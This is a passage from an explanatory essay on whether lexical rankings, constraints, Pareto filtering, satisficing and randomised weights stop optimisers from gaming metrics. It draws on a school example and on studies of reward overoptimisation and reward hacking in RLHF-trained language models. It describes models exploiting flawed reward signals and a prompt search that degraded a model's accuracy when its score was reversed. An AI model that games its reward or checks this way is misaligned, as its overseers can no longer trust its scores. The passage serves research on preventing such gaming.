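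Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds a lexically optimal policy under certain conditions, including that the tolerance is smaller than any difference between the true values of two actions. Those differences are usually unknown in advance. With a larger tolerance τ, the total for the top reward can eventually fall short by up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the system discounts each further step into the future. If τ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall can reach 10, because small concessions at every step add up. A similar limit applies to the second reward, but not to the third or any below it.

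The second family adjusts the policy directly. It raises the top reward first, then the next one while penalising any significant drop in the first. In practice, each adjustment follows a weighted sum of all the rewards, and the algorithm changes the weights during training. A system can therefore learn a strict ranking by following weighted sums, as long as the weights don't stay fixed.

The researchers tested both families on three simulated tasks, with safety ranked first and performance second:

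- In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, the agent from the first family was fairly safe and performed about as well as standard single-reward agents. Agents from the second family reduced unsafe behaviour more aggressively and performed less well.
- On a grid with unsafe squares, where random moves sometimes pushed the agent off course, the agent from the first family was the safest of all but earned no reward. Agents from the second family earned the most.
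- At a busy road junction, every agent crashed about as often as one acting at random. They still got better at reaching their destination.

The result on the grid is consistent with a strict ranking, under which the slightest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward. But the second family earned plenty of reward with the same ranking, so the learning method may be partly to blame. Skalse and colleagues describe the result at the junction as failing gracefully. Someone who ranked safety first might disagree, because the agents improved only on the second priority. The tasks don't show whether a strict ranking resists gaming, because the safety metric counted actual unsafe events in the simulation.

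### When strict priority makes sense

Some preferences call for a strict ranking. Expected utility theory normally assumes *continuity*, which means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms but not continuity can still be described by utilities, but it may take a list of them, compared lexically (each later one is used only to break ties in those before it). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple case in which this happens, where one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than no chance. Under the paper's other assumptions, the chooser must first compare the probabilities of avoiding that outcome, and consider everything else only if these are equal.

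Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent whose shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe region. If the agent minimises distance plus a penalty for time spent in the region, it cuts through part of it. If safety is ranked first, it goes all the way round. A constraint that allows no risk has the same effect, but the designer has to know that zero risk is achievable. With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't need to know this, because the agent takes the lowest risk possible. Skalse and colleagues also count this as an advantage.

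A strict ranking makes tiny differences in risk decisive. An agent that ranks safety first would choose a 99.9999% chance of safety with nothing else achieved over a 99.9998% chance with every other goal achieved. If the agent can always reduce the risk a little further, the second priority never affects its choices. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a strict ranking is appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

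The ranking is more useful when many options fully satisfy the top metric. Suppose inspectors check whether the school told weak pupils to stay at home on test day, and the designer ranks this yes-or-no result above both test scores. All the plans that avoid this trick tie for first place, so the sum of the two scores can decide between them, and no test score can make up for using it.

Putting inspection results first works only if the inspectors are reliable. If they wrongly fail an honest school, it ranks below every school that passed, however badly those schools teach. If they pass a school that inflated its scores, it competes with honest schools on those scores.

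## Does setting limits on metrics, rather than maximising them, avoid the problem?

Setting limits on metrics stops a high score on one metric from making up for an unacceptable score on another. When a new trick makes one metric easier to raise, limits still keep the others from falling too far, while a fixed set of weights doesn't. But a limit doesn't reduce the pressure on whatever the optimiser still maximises, and it helps little if the limited metric can also be gamed. The designer also needs evidence about the true goal to know where to set the limits.

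### A binding limit acts as a weight

*Constrained optimisation* means maximising one quantity while keeping others within limits. A *floor* is the lowest value allowed for a metric, and a *cap* is the highest. If the school maximises metric 1 with a floor of 5 on metric 2, it chooses balanced work from both the original menu and the harder one, where no weighted sum selects balanced work. A thresholded lexical ordering that puts metric 2 first gives the same result. The two rules differ only when no option reaches the floor, because the constrained rule then has no answer.

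The objection does better when the school can trade one metric smoothly for the other. Suppose it can reach any pair of scores on or inside the quarter circle M1² + M2² = 100, where M1 is the reading score and M2 the arithmetic score. With a floor of 6 on arithmetic, the best it can do in reading is 8, because 8² + 6² = 100. The method of *Lagrange multipliers* finds a weighted sum that leads to the same choice:

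1. Replace the floor with a price. Multiply the amount by which M2 exceeds 6 by a number λ, called the multiplier, and add the result to M1. The total is M1 + λ(M2 − 6).
2. Find the point with the highest total for a given λ. On this circle, the best scores are in the same ratio as their weights, so M2/M1 = λ.
3. Choose λ so that this point just meets the floor. With M2 = 6 and M1 = 8, λ is 0.75.
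4. Drop the constant −6λ, which is the same for every option. The school now maximises M1 + 0.75·M2, or equivalently 4·M1 + 3·M2.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the reading score falls as the arithmetic floor rises. Raising the floor from 6 to 6.1 lowers the school's reading score by about 0.076 points, or roughly 0.75 per point of arithmetic. If the school would exceed the floor anyway, the floor doesn't lower its reading score and the multiplier is zero.

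This is the best argument for the objection. Someone who saw the school choose (8, 6) could not tell whether it was respecting a floor or maximising a weighted sum. The same algebra applies to training language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) writes the whole constrained problem in terms of one "aggregated reward", in which each metric with a limit is weighted by its multiplier.

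### When a new trick appears

Now suppose the school discovers a trick that doubles its reading score without teaching anyone to read. The frontier becomes (M1/2)² + M2² = 100, and the two rules no longer agree:

| Rule | Before the trick | After the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise M1 with M2 at least 6 | (8, 6) | (16, 6) |
| Maximise 4·M1 + 3·M2 | (8, 6) | (18.7, 3.5) |

The school stops teaching arithmetic under fixed weights because reading points have become easier to earn. The floor keeps it teaching as much reading and arithmetic as before, although its reading score is inflated. The multiplier has doubled to 1.5, so the matching weights are now 4 and 6. As with Nash bargaining, the rule corresponds to different weights on different menus. This helps here, because a designer using weights would have had to know about the trick and change them.

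The result is the opposite if the trick doubles the arithmetic score instead. The school can then meet the floor of 6 with a real arithmetic level of only 3, and it puts the rest of its effort into reading, which reaches a real level of 9.5. The fixed weights lead to real levels of 5.5 in reading and 8.3 in arithmetic, which is better both in total and for the weaker subject. A floor therefore protects a metric only from tricks that work on other metrics.

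### Why the weights don't replace the limit

Knowing the right weights may not be enough to enforce a limit, even if the menu stays the same. Suppose the school can mix the options on the original menu, and its average arithmetic score must be at least 4.5. The best plan is to choose between balanced work and the push on metric 1 by a fair coin toss, which gives average scores of (8.5, 4.5). The multiplier is 0.6, but balanced work, the push and the coin toss all have the same weighted sum under that multiplier, so a school that maximised the sum could choose the push every time and break the limit.

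The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) why using the multipliers as "conversion factors" to merge several rewards into one can fail to solve the original constrained problem. Any fixed reward of the standard kind has at least one best policy that never randomises, but the best policy under a limit on an average may have to randomise. In that case the merged reward has many best policies, and some of them don't solve the original problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise counts constrained problems among the goals that no fixed reward function can express.

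Szepesvári points out that randomising what each visitor to a website sees also makes it harder to explain the result or hold anyone accountable for it. But if the designer forbids randomising, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Floors and caps

A floor on one metric does not reduce the optimiser's incentive to game whatever it still maximises. In the example, the floor on arithmetic did not discourage the trick in reading. The school also has no reason to score above the floor in arithmetic. If it had scored 6 in reading and 8 in arithmetic before the designer introduced the rule, it would now cut arithmetic to 6 so that it could raise reading to 8.

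Anything without a metric also has no minimum limit. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which many features of the world compete for limited resources and the metric covers only some of them. Maximising the metric drives every other feature to its lowest possible value, because reducing one of them always frees resources for the features the metric covers.

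In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can fall below zero, and the available options satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0). This is worse than a starting point of (3, 3) but slightly better than one of (2, 2), because beauty cannot fall any further. A floor of 3 on beauty would raise the total to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64, but enforcing it would require a way to measure beauty.

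A cap limits the pressure on the maximised metric itself. If good teaching can raise the reading score to 8, and only drilling can raise it further, the designer can give no extra credit for scores above 8. The school then has no reason to drill for a higher score. A stricter cap, which forbids any score above 8, would also punish a school that found a better way to teach.

Developers can also give less credit for each further gain in a metric. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes training rewards that have an upper bound and diminishing returns near it, so that a model gains little by pushing one exploitable metric higher. It warns that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

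A cap limits a score, but not how the school produces it. Suppose the school gets credit for reading up to 8 and for every point in arithmetic. It scores about 7.1 on both without the trick. Using the trick raises its scores to 8 in reading and 9.2 in arithmetic, but the real reading level is only 4.

If the designer can identify the exploit, it is better to limit that exploit directly. *IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that reflects good answers and a part that reflects gaming, and one of its methods caps the second part. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a hard constraint, such as a filter on permitted changes, can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a general penalty for changing behaviour.

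### Limits on averages

On the harder menu, tossing a coin to choose between the two pushes gives each subject an average of 6. This meets a floor of 5 on each average, even though either push leaves one subject at 2. A floor on each result would rule out both pushes and leave balanced work at (5, 5). With a limit on the average, a high result can still make up for a low one, but across occasions instead of across metrics.

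Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a limit. Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and proposes an alternative that counts the harm in each unsafe answer and gives no credit for answers that are safer than necessary. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with the alternative.

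Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets the limit on average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore develops a method that guarantees the model meets the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, which constrains the distribution of harm scores instead of their average.

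Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. They chose to limit average harm rather than the harm of each answer because training would otherwise depend on the worst violation, which they expected to make it brittle.

### An experiment with two reward models

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, carried out what they believe was the first study of overoptimisation with several reward models combined. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model saw part of a conversation and had to write the next line. Two rewards compared its reply with the one in the dataset:

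- *METEOR* measured how similar the wording was, allowing for synonyms.
- The *intent* score measured whether both replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information.

Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers combined six other metrics into one evaluation score to approximate the true goal. Three measured similarity to the original reply, and three measured the variety and length of the model's language.

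They first trained the model on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward level at which the score began to fall that reward's *proxy point*. They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards and fitted a surface. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points. The researchers attribute this to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. A designer who sets each limit separately can therefore get both wrong.

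The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The researchers compared five ways of using the two rewards:

| Method | What training maximises | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Both rewards, with fixed weights and a KL penalty | None |
| Fixed targets | Closeness of both rewards to their thresholds, with fixed weights | None |
| Caps | Both rewards, with fixed weights | At most the threshold |
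| Floors | Similarity to the original model | At least the threshold |
| Exact values | Similarity to the original model | Equal to the threshold |

The last three methods adjust their multipliers during training. With exact values, for example, the system repeats three steps:

1. It measures the model's average score on each reward.
2. It raises a reward's multiplier if the score is below the threshold and lowers it if the score is above. The multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes that reward down.
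3. It updates the model to increase a weighted sum of the rewards and similarity to the original model, using the current multipliers as weights.

As in lexicographic reinforcement learning, each update follows a weighted sum, but the weights change during training.

Floors and exact values led to the best evaluation scores, and exact values did slightly better at the end. With floors, the intent score continued to rise past its threshold, which may explain the difference. The floors worked well partly because the system was maximising similarity to the original model, which conflicted with both rewards and so left little pressure to exceed the floors. Setting a floor on one reward while maximising the other would not have had this effect.

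Caps did worse than floors or exact values. The model and the multipliers kept overcorrecting, so the scores swung up and down. The researchers think this instability caused the poorer result, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a stable cap would work.

The results also depended on the thresholds. When the researchers lowered them by 10%, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Raising them by 10% also made the final result worse, because training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds from the fitted surface worked better than those found for each reward separately. In a test with three times as much training, exact values gave more stable results than the weighted sum, whose weights the researchers had chosen for the original training length.

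Finding the thresholds required several training runs. The researchers gave the fixed-weight methods the same number of runs for tuning, so the comparison was reasonably fair. They also built a version that searches for thresholds during a single, longer run, but it still needs the evaluation score during that run.

The experiment shows that limits can outperform fixed weights when the designer has some access to the true goal. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose an evaluation score so that it would fall when training pushed either reward too far. They used this score both to set the thresholds and to judge the results. They tested only one task and two rewards.

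### Later tests of the method

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a larger language model, with seven billion parameters. They used only one reward model, so their experiment tests the effect of a limit but not how well limits combine metrics. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The method kept the reward near its threshold as intended, but the gold score continued to change. They concluded that the reward alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimisation begins.

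The school's trick shows how this can happen. A reading score of 8 can come from a real level of 8, or from a real level of 4 plus the trick. If an optimiser gradually replaces teaching with the trick, the score stays at its limit while the true value falls.

Dai and colleagues instead limited the model's answers by discouraging words that would be out of place in the reward model's training data. The reward model and the gold model agreed on whether an answer was better than the original model's about 76% of the time when the answer contained no such words, compared with 58% when it did. The method reached the highest gold scores in their tests. It relies on the reward model being accurate for familiar answers, and they left extending it to several rewards for future work.

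The older method was also unstable in their test. Li and colleagues explain that the usual guarantees apply to the average of all versions of a model produced during training, whereas a developer releases the last one. Even in a simple problem, a model and a multiplier that are updated in response to each other can spiral away from the solution. Their algorithm predicts the next change and corrects for it. They prove that it settles on the best solution in an idealised setting and close to it with practical models.

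### Satisficing

Another approach is to stop maximising once the results are good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* and argued in the 1950s that people make decisions this way. On the harder menu, a school that accepts any option scoring at least 5 on both metrics chooses balanced work.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models by maximising one goal, such as helpfulness, with floors on the others. This is constrained optimisation, so the pressure on helpfulness remains. The method, SITAlign, works while the model is writing and doesn't retrain it. In one test with a floor on harmlessness and GPT-4 as the judge, its rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than a leading weighted-sum method's.

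A pure satisficer would set thresholds for everything and maximise nothing. This removes the pressure to find the most extreme option, but it doesn't rule that option out. If both thresholds are 6, the inflated score of (16, 6) passes just as (8, 6) does. Uncertainty can also bring the pressure back, because a school that wants to be as sure as possible of passing will aim well above the threshold and may use a trick to get there.

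An informal 2024 essay, *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart*, recommends treating pleasure as a measurement of whether life is going well, rather than as something to maximise. In its example of a mistake, someone decides that sugar cravings exist only to keep the body fuelled, and so lives on olive oil and vitamins. The cravings would continue, and the diet could be fatal. The essay suggests predicting which bad feelings will arise and how before trying such an experiment, and probably stopping if the prediction is wrong. It argues that this caution helps when people or machines have limited power to optimise, but concedes that it doesn't solve the problem for an AI with unlimited power.

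### Where the limits come from

Researchers often say little about how to choose a limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limit on harm only as "user-specified". *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) tries several limits, finds that looser ones make answers more helpful but less harmless, and selects 1.495 for its good trade-off between the two. Choosing a limit this way means deciding how much harmlessness to give up for helpfulness, which is the same decision as choosing weights.

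Other researchers calculate the limit from a metric. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a floor on helpfulness at 70% of the way from the starting policy's average score to the average obtained by always choosing the higher-scoring answer. A floor set this way is probably achievable. But both averages come from the learned reward model, so if it overrates some answers, the error also affects the floor.

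The SITAlign paper used outside evidence to choose its limit. A harmlessness model scored generated answers to a set of questions, and GPT-4 judged which ones were harmless. GPT-4 approved over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 on a scale from −36 to 0, so −12 seemed a reasonable floor. But these answers were produced without any pressure to pass, and answers that an optimiser pushes just above the limit may be worse than ordinary ones with the same score. GPT-4 also judged the final results, so any mistake it made about harmlessness could affect both the limit and the test.

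A well-chosen limit still fails if the metric measures the wrong thing. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's harmfulness model reacted to alarming words. It marked as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that a character could not realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It could also miss harmful answers without such words. When they trained a new harmfulness model on direct labels of safe and unsafe answers and introduced their fixed penalty, human judges preferred the resulting answers about 60% of the time. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much the better metric contributed.

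A designer who can't set a limit in advance could let the optimiser run and stop it when the true value starts to fall. Neth points out that the designer would then need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, not exactly what it is. But harm may appear late, and an unrelated event may cause a fall or hide one. The metric is not a reliable signal to stop, because the true value may begin to fall while the metric is still rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* therefore recommends a source of evidence about quality that the optimiser cannot influence.

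## Does keeping every undominated option avoid the problem?

Keeping every undominated option postpones the choice of weights, but it doesn't remove gamed options. An option with the highest score on one metric normally survives however badly it does on the others, and the filter removes fewer options as the designer adds metrics. The filter is more useful as a first step, to shorten the list for a judge who can see what the metrics miss or to keep a search from settling too early.

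### What the filter removes

*Pareto set selection* keeps only the options in a menu's Pareto set, so the designer never has to decide how many points of one metric are worth a point of another. If the school adds half-hearted work to its original menu, this method removes it but keeps balanced work and both pushes. If the school then picked one of the three remaining options at random, the average true value would be 3.7, compared with 2 from using one metric and 7 from adding the two with equal weights.

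On the harder menu, balanced work scores (5, 5). No weighted sum can select it, but the filter keeps it because neither push dominates it. If the designer also counts a coin toss between the two pushes as an option and compares average scores, the filter discards balanced work because the coin toss dominates it.

Under an axiom called Negative Dominance, someone may prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Independence, a standard axiom, requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the two axioms conflict if preferences leave options unranked over a rich enough range. A designer who leaves options unranked in this way must therefore give up one of these two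 plausible axioms.

A designer who refuses to compare points on different metrics has few alternatives to this filter. Suppose a combined ranking must agree with the metrics when they are unanimous, and whether it places one option at least as high as another must depend only on which metrics do so. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves that, with three or more options, a ranking that may be incomplete meets such conditions only if it is *oligarchic*. An oligarchic ranking places one option at least as high as another exactly when every metric in some fixed group does. This is the Pareto rule if the group contains all the metrics, and a ranking by a single metric if it contains only one.

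### Adding metrics weakens the filter

Suppose a menu has 1,000 options with random scores, and the metrics are independent of each other. The expected number of undominated options grows quickly:

| Number of metrics | Expected undominated options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

Write A(n, m) for the expected number among n options with m metrics. With one metric, only the top option survives, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more metrics, the calculation has three steps:

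1. Sort the options by the last metric, best first. Nothing below an option in this order can dominate it.
2. The option in place k therefore survives if none of the k − 1 options above it beats it on all the other m − 1 metrics. Among the top k options, an average of A(k, m − 1) are undominated on those metrics, and each is equally likely to be one of them. The chance is A(k, m − 1)/k.
3. Add these chances for every place from 1 to n, which gives A(n, m) = Σ A(k, m − 1)/k.

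With two metrics the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 7.5 for 1,000 options.

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) finds that the filter stops working at about 2 log₂ n metrics, where n is the number of options. For 1,000 options, that is about 20 metrics. The chance that one option beats another on all 20 is about one in a million, and there are about a million ordered pairs of options, so the filter removes only about one option.

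Real metrics are seldom independent. Fewer options are undominated if the metrics rise and fall together, and more are undominated if improving one metric usually worsens another. In some of the artificial test sets in *ND-Tree-based update* (2016), a paper on sorting options quickly, almost every option was undominated once there were seven or more metrics.

Adding a metric never removes a previously undominated option, except by breaking a tie. Suppose the designer adds an art score of 7 for balanced work and 0 for each push. Balanced work now scores higher on an equally weighted sum, by 21 to 12, and a floor of 1 on art would rule out both pushes. The Pareto filter still keeps the pushes, because each has the highest score on one of the old metrics. The usual advice to add metrics that expose gaming therefore doesn't work with this filter alone.

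### The final choice

The school can follow only one plan, so someone has to choose among the undominated ones. If they use a weighted sum with positive weights, removing the dominated plans first makes no difference, because a dominated plan can never have the highest score. The objection to combining metrics then still applies.

Some search methods instead score whole sets of options. One such score is *hypervolume*. With two metrics, it is the area, measured from a chosen reference point, of all the points that at least one option in the set matches or beats on both metrics. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) lists hypervolume methods among the ways to handle many metrics.

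With a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolume of a single option is the product of its scores, and maximizing it selects balanced work on the harder menu. When there is room for two options, the method drops balanced work, because the pushes together cover an area of 36, while balanced work and one push cover 35. If the reference point moves to (1, 1), the areas become 17 and 21, and the method keeps balanced work. A set score has no explicit weights, but the designer's choice of reference point can decide which options are kept.

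A judge who sees something the metrics miss can choose better than a formula. Suppose an inspector watches lessons under each plan. Any formula based on the two test scores must treat plans with equal scores alike, but the inspector can tell teaching from drilling. An accurate inspector would choose balanced work from either menu, and with the filter she would not have to inspect half-hearted work.

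This works best with few metrics. With two, the inspector would have about seven of the 1,000 random options left to examine, but with ten she would have 765. A longer list also makes her own errors matter more. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much the top-rated candidate can be overrated, and it is about 60% higher with 157 candidates than with seven. If schools learn what she looks for, they can game her verdict too. The filter may also have already discarded the best plan if a gamed one beat it on every metric.

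### Can an agent leave options unranked?

A defender of the objection could argue that any agent (a person or system that makes choices) must end up with a single ranking if it acts well over time. Writers on LessWrong have debated whether an agent can leave some options unranked without ending up worse off.

In 2019 John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* that it can. His example is someone who won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. This person acts like a committee of two members, each of whom can veto any change that makes them worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee, with enough members, can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options.

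If each committee member represents a metric, the committee accepts a change only when no score falls. A school that starts with balanced work will keep it, but a school that starts with either push will keep that too. Hidden weights can't explain this, because no weights make all three plans tie. The rule therefore protects a school that is already honest but doesn't reform one that is already gaming its metrics.

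Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. In *there are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley tells the two apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg. Likewise, if the push on metric 1 improves from (10, 2) to (11, 2), it still doesn't dominate balanced work at (7, 7).

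Leaving some options unranked can instead mean using a range of weights. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) extends Harsanyi's theorem to rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. If each person has a complete ranking but society doesn't, society's ranking corresponds to a set of weightings, and one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high under every weighting in the set. The Pareto rule is the extreme case, in which the set contains every possible weighting.

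A smaller set of weightings removes more options. If the designer is sure only that metric 1 deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, balanced work at (7, 7) beats both pushes under every weighting in that range, so narrowing the weights helps. On the harder menu, both pushes beat balanced work throughout the same range, which removes the best option.

#### The risk of a bad sequence

Suppose the school switches from balanced work to the push on metric 1, and later from the push to half-hearted work at (6, 5). Neither switch goes against its ranking, which places the push neither above nor below the other two plans. But the school ends up with lower scores on both metrics than it started with.

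Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. A school that followed it would not move from the push to half-hearted work. He argues that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. He also points out that the complete class theorem assumes a complete ranking, so it can't show that an agent needs one.

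Later that year, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that agents with unranked options have a reason to complete their rankings. They imagine sharing a pizza and receiving random offers to swap it. Both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth likes anchovy less than either, and Lorell likes it more than either, so one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and the other two. They can both do better with a contract:

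1. With some probability, Wentworth gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy. This makes anchovy more common.
2. With some other probability, Lorell gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This makes anchovy less common.
3. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

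Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if a single utility function can represent them. They argue that agents that start without a single ranking will acquire one. They also list weaknesses in this argument. The two people ignore the future when they consider each swap but plan ahead when they sign the contract, and if they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract they both want.

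*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply by Sami Petersen, proposes a rule for an agent that compares whole plans instead of single swaps. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and follows any that wasn't worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proves that, even without a complete ranking, such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee, even under uncertainty.

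Petersen also asks whether the agent's past choices could gradually leave it with a complete ranking in practice. Unexpected new options can have this effect, but he proves that it is limited. For the proof, he assumes that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. This assumption often fails for metrics. For example, balanced work and the push on metric 1 both dominate a plan that scores (6, 1), but neither dominates the other.

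Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen thinks it matters which plans were acceptable beforehand, not which one the agent happened to choose. The fungibility theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because its weights need to fit only one choice at a time.

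These arguments all assume that the scales are what the agent really wants, so a "loss" means a worse score. None of them is about gaming. A school that follows Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule will never swap balanced work for half-hearted work, but it can settle permanently on a push. A contract of the kind Wentworth and Lorell describe may not help either, because the completed ranking could favour a push.

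### Lexicase selection

*Genetic programming* is a search method that improves a population of computer programs by repeatedly choosing some as parents and making altered copies of them. The usual way of choosing parents relies on each program's average error over many test cases. *Lexicase selection* treats each case as a separate metric and uses a new random order of priority for each parent:

1. Shuffle the test cases.
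2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Among these, keep only the best on the next case, and continue until one program is left or the cases run out.
4. If several programs are left, choose one at random.

La Cava and colleagues compare this with *tournament selection*, which here draws two programs at random and keeps the one with the lower average error. Their example has five programs and four cases:

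| Program | Errors on the four cases | Average error | Chance with lexicase | Chance with tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 2.5 | 21% | 28% |

Program 4 has the worst average, but lexicase has a good chance of selecting it as a parent because no program beats it on the first two cases. Lexicase never selects Program 2, even though it ties for the best average and no other program dominates it. Program 2 ties for best on the second case, but whichever case comes next, one of the programs it tied with does better.

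La Cava and colleagues prove that lexicase selects only undominated programs that are best, or tied for best, on at least one case. On the school's original menu, lexicase therefore always selects a push and never balanced work. This makes it worse for the pupils, with only two metrics, than choosing at random from the Pareto set.

Like other strict rankings, lexicase works poorly when scores vary continuously, because ties are rare. *Epsilon-lexicase* adds a tolerance. For each case, the tolerance is the median distance of the programs' errors from the median error. On the school's original menu, the reading scores are 7, 10 and 2, so the median is 7, the distances from it are 0, 3 and 5, and the tolerance is 3. Balanced work is within the tolerance on both metrics, so it wins whichever metric comes first. On the harder menu the tolerance is also 3, but balanced work is five points behind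 the best score, so a push wins again.

Lexicase has frequently beaten other selection methods at evolving programs that must pass a set of tests, according to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023). On regression problems, where the program must predict a number, La Cava and colleagues found that epsilon-lexicase beat several other ways of keeping a population varied. These methods work well for search, where a program that solves one hard case may contain a part that a later program needs. But when the search ended, La Cava and colleagues still chose the program with the lowest average squared error.

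### Pareto search for better prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply a similar idea to *prompts*, the written instructions that tell a language model how to do a task. Their method, also called GEPA, repeats five steps:

1. It finds the prompts with the best score on each of a set of validation tasks.
2. It sets aside any prompt that isn't best on at least one task or that another prompt dominates.
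3. It picks one of the remaining prompts at random, giving a better chance to those that are best on more tasks.
4. A language model reads a record of how that prompt performed on a few training tasks and rewrites it.
5. If the new prompt does better on those training tasks, it joins the pool.

The researchers tested the selection rule by changing only that part of the method. Across four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, from 48.8 to 61.3. Always rewriting the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the four prompts with the best averages raised it by 5.1. In the run they illustrate, the search that always rewrote the best prompt found one improvement and then spent the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

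Keeping specialists can also help if their strengths can be combined. In systems that use several prompts, the researchers merged prompts from separate lines of descent. Across six benchmarks, merging raised the total gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 with Qwen3 8B.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation tasks, so the final choice weights every task equally. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on GEPA, notes that the Pareto filter affects only which prompts become parents. A prompt that is second best on every task can never be a parent, but it stays in the pool and can still be returned if its average is the highest.

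The benchmarks measured scores on new questions but didn't test resistance to gaming. The same search will also optimize for a harmful target. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to reward wrong answers, GEPA found a prompt containing irrelevant trivia that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

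## Does changing or hiding the weights avoid the problem?

Changing or hiding the weights can make an optimiser spread its effort over more metrics, but usually only if it is risk-averse and has to choose before it knows the weights. An optimiser that aims only to maximise its average score treats random weights as if they were fixed at their averages, so it still maximises a fixed weighted sum. Randomly leaving out criteria when training language models has slowed gaming but hasn't stopped it.

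### Unseen examinations and published rankings

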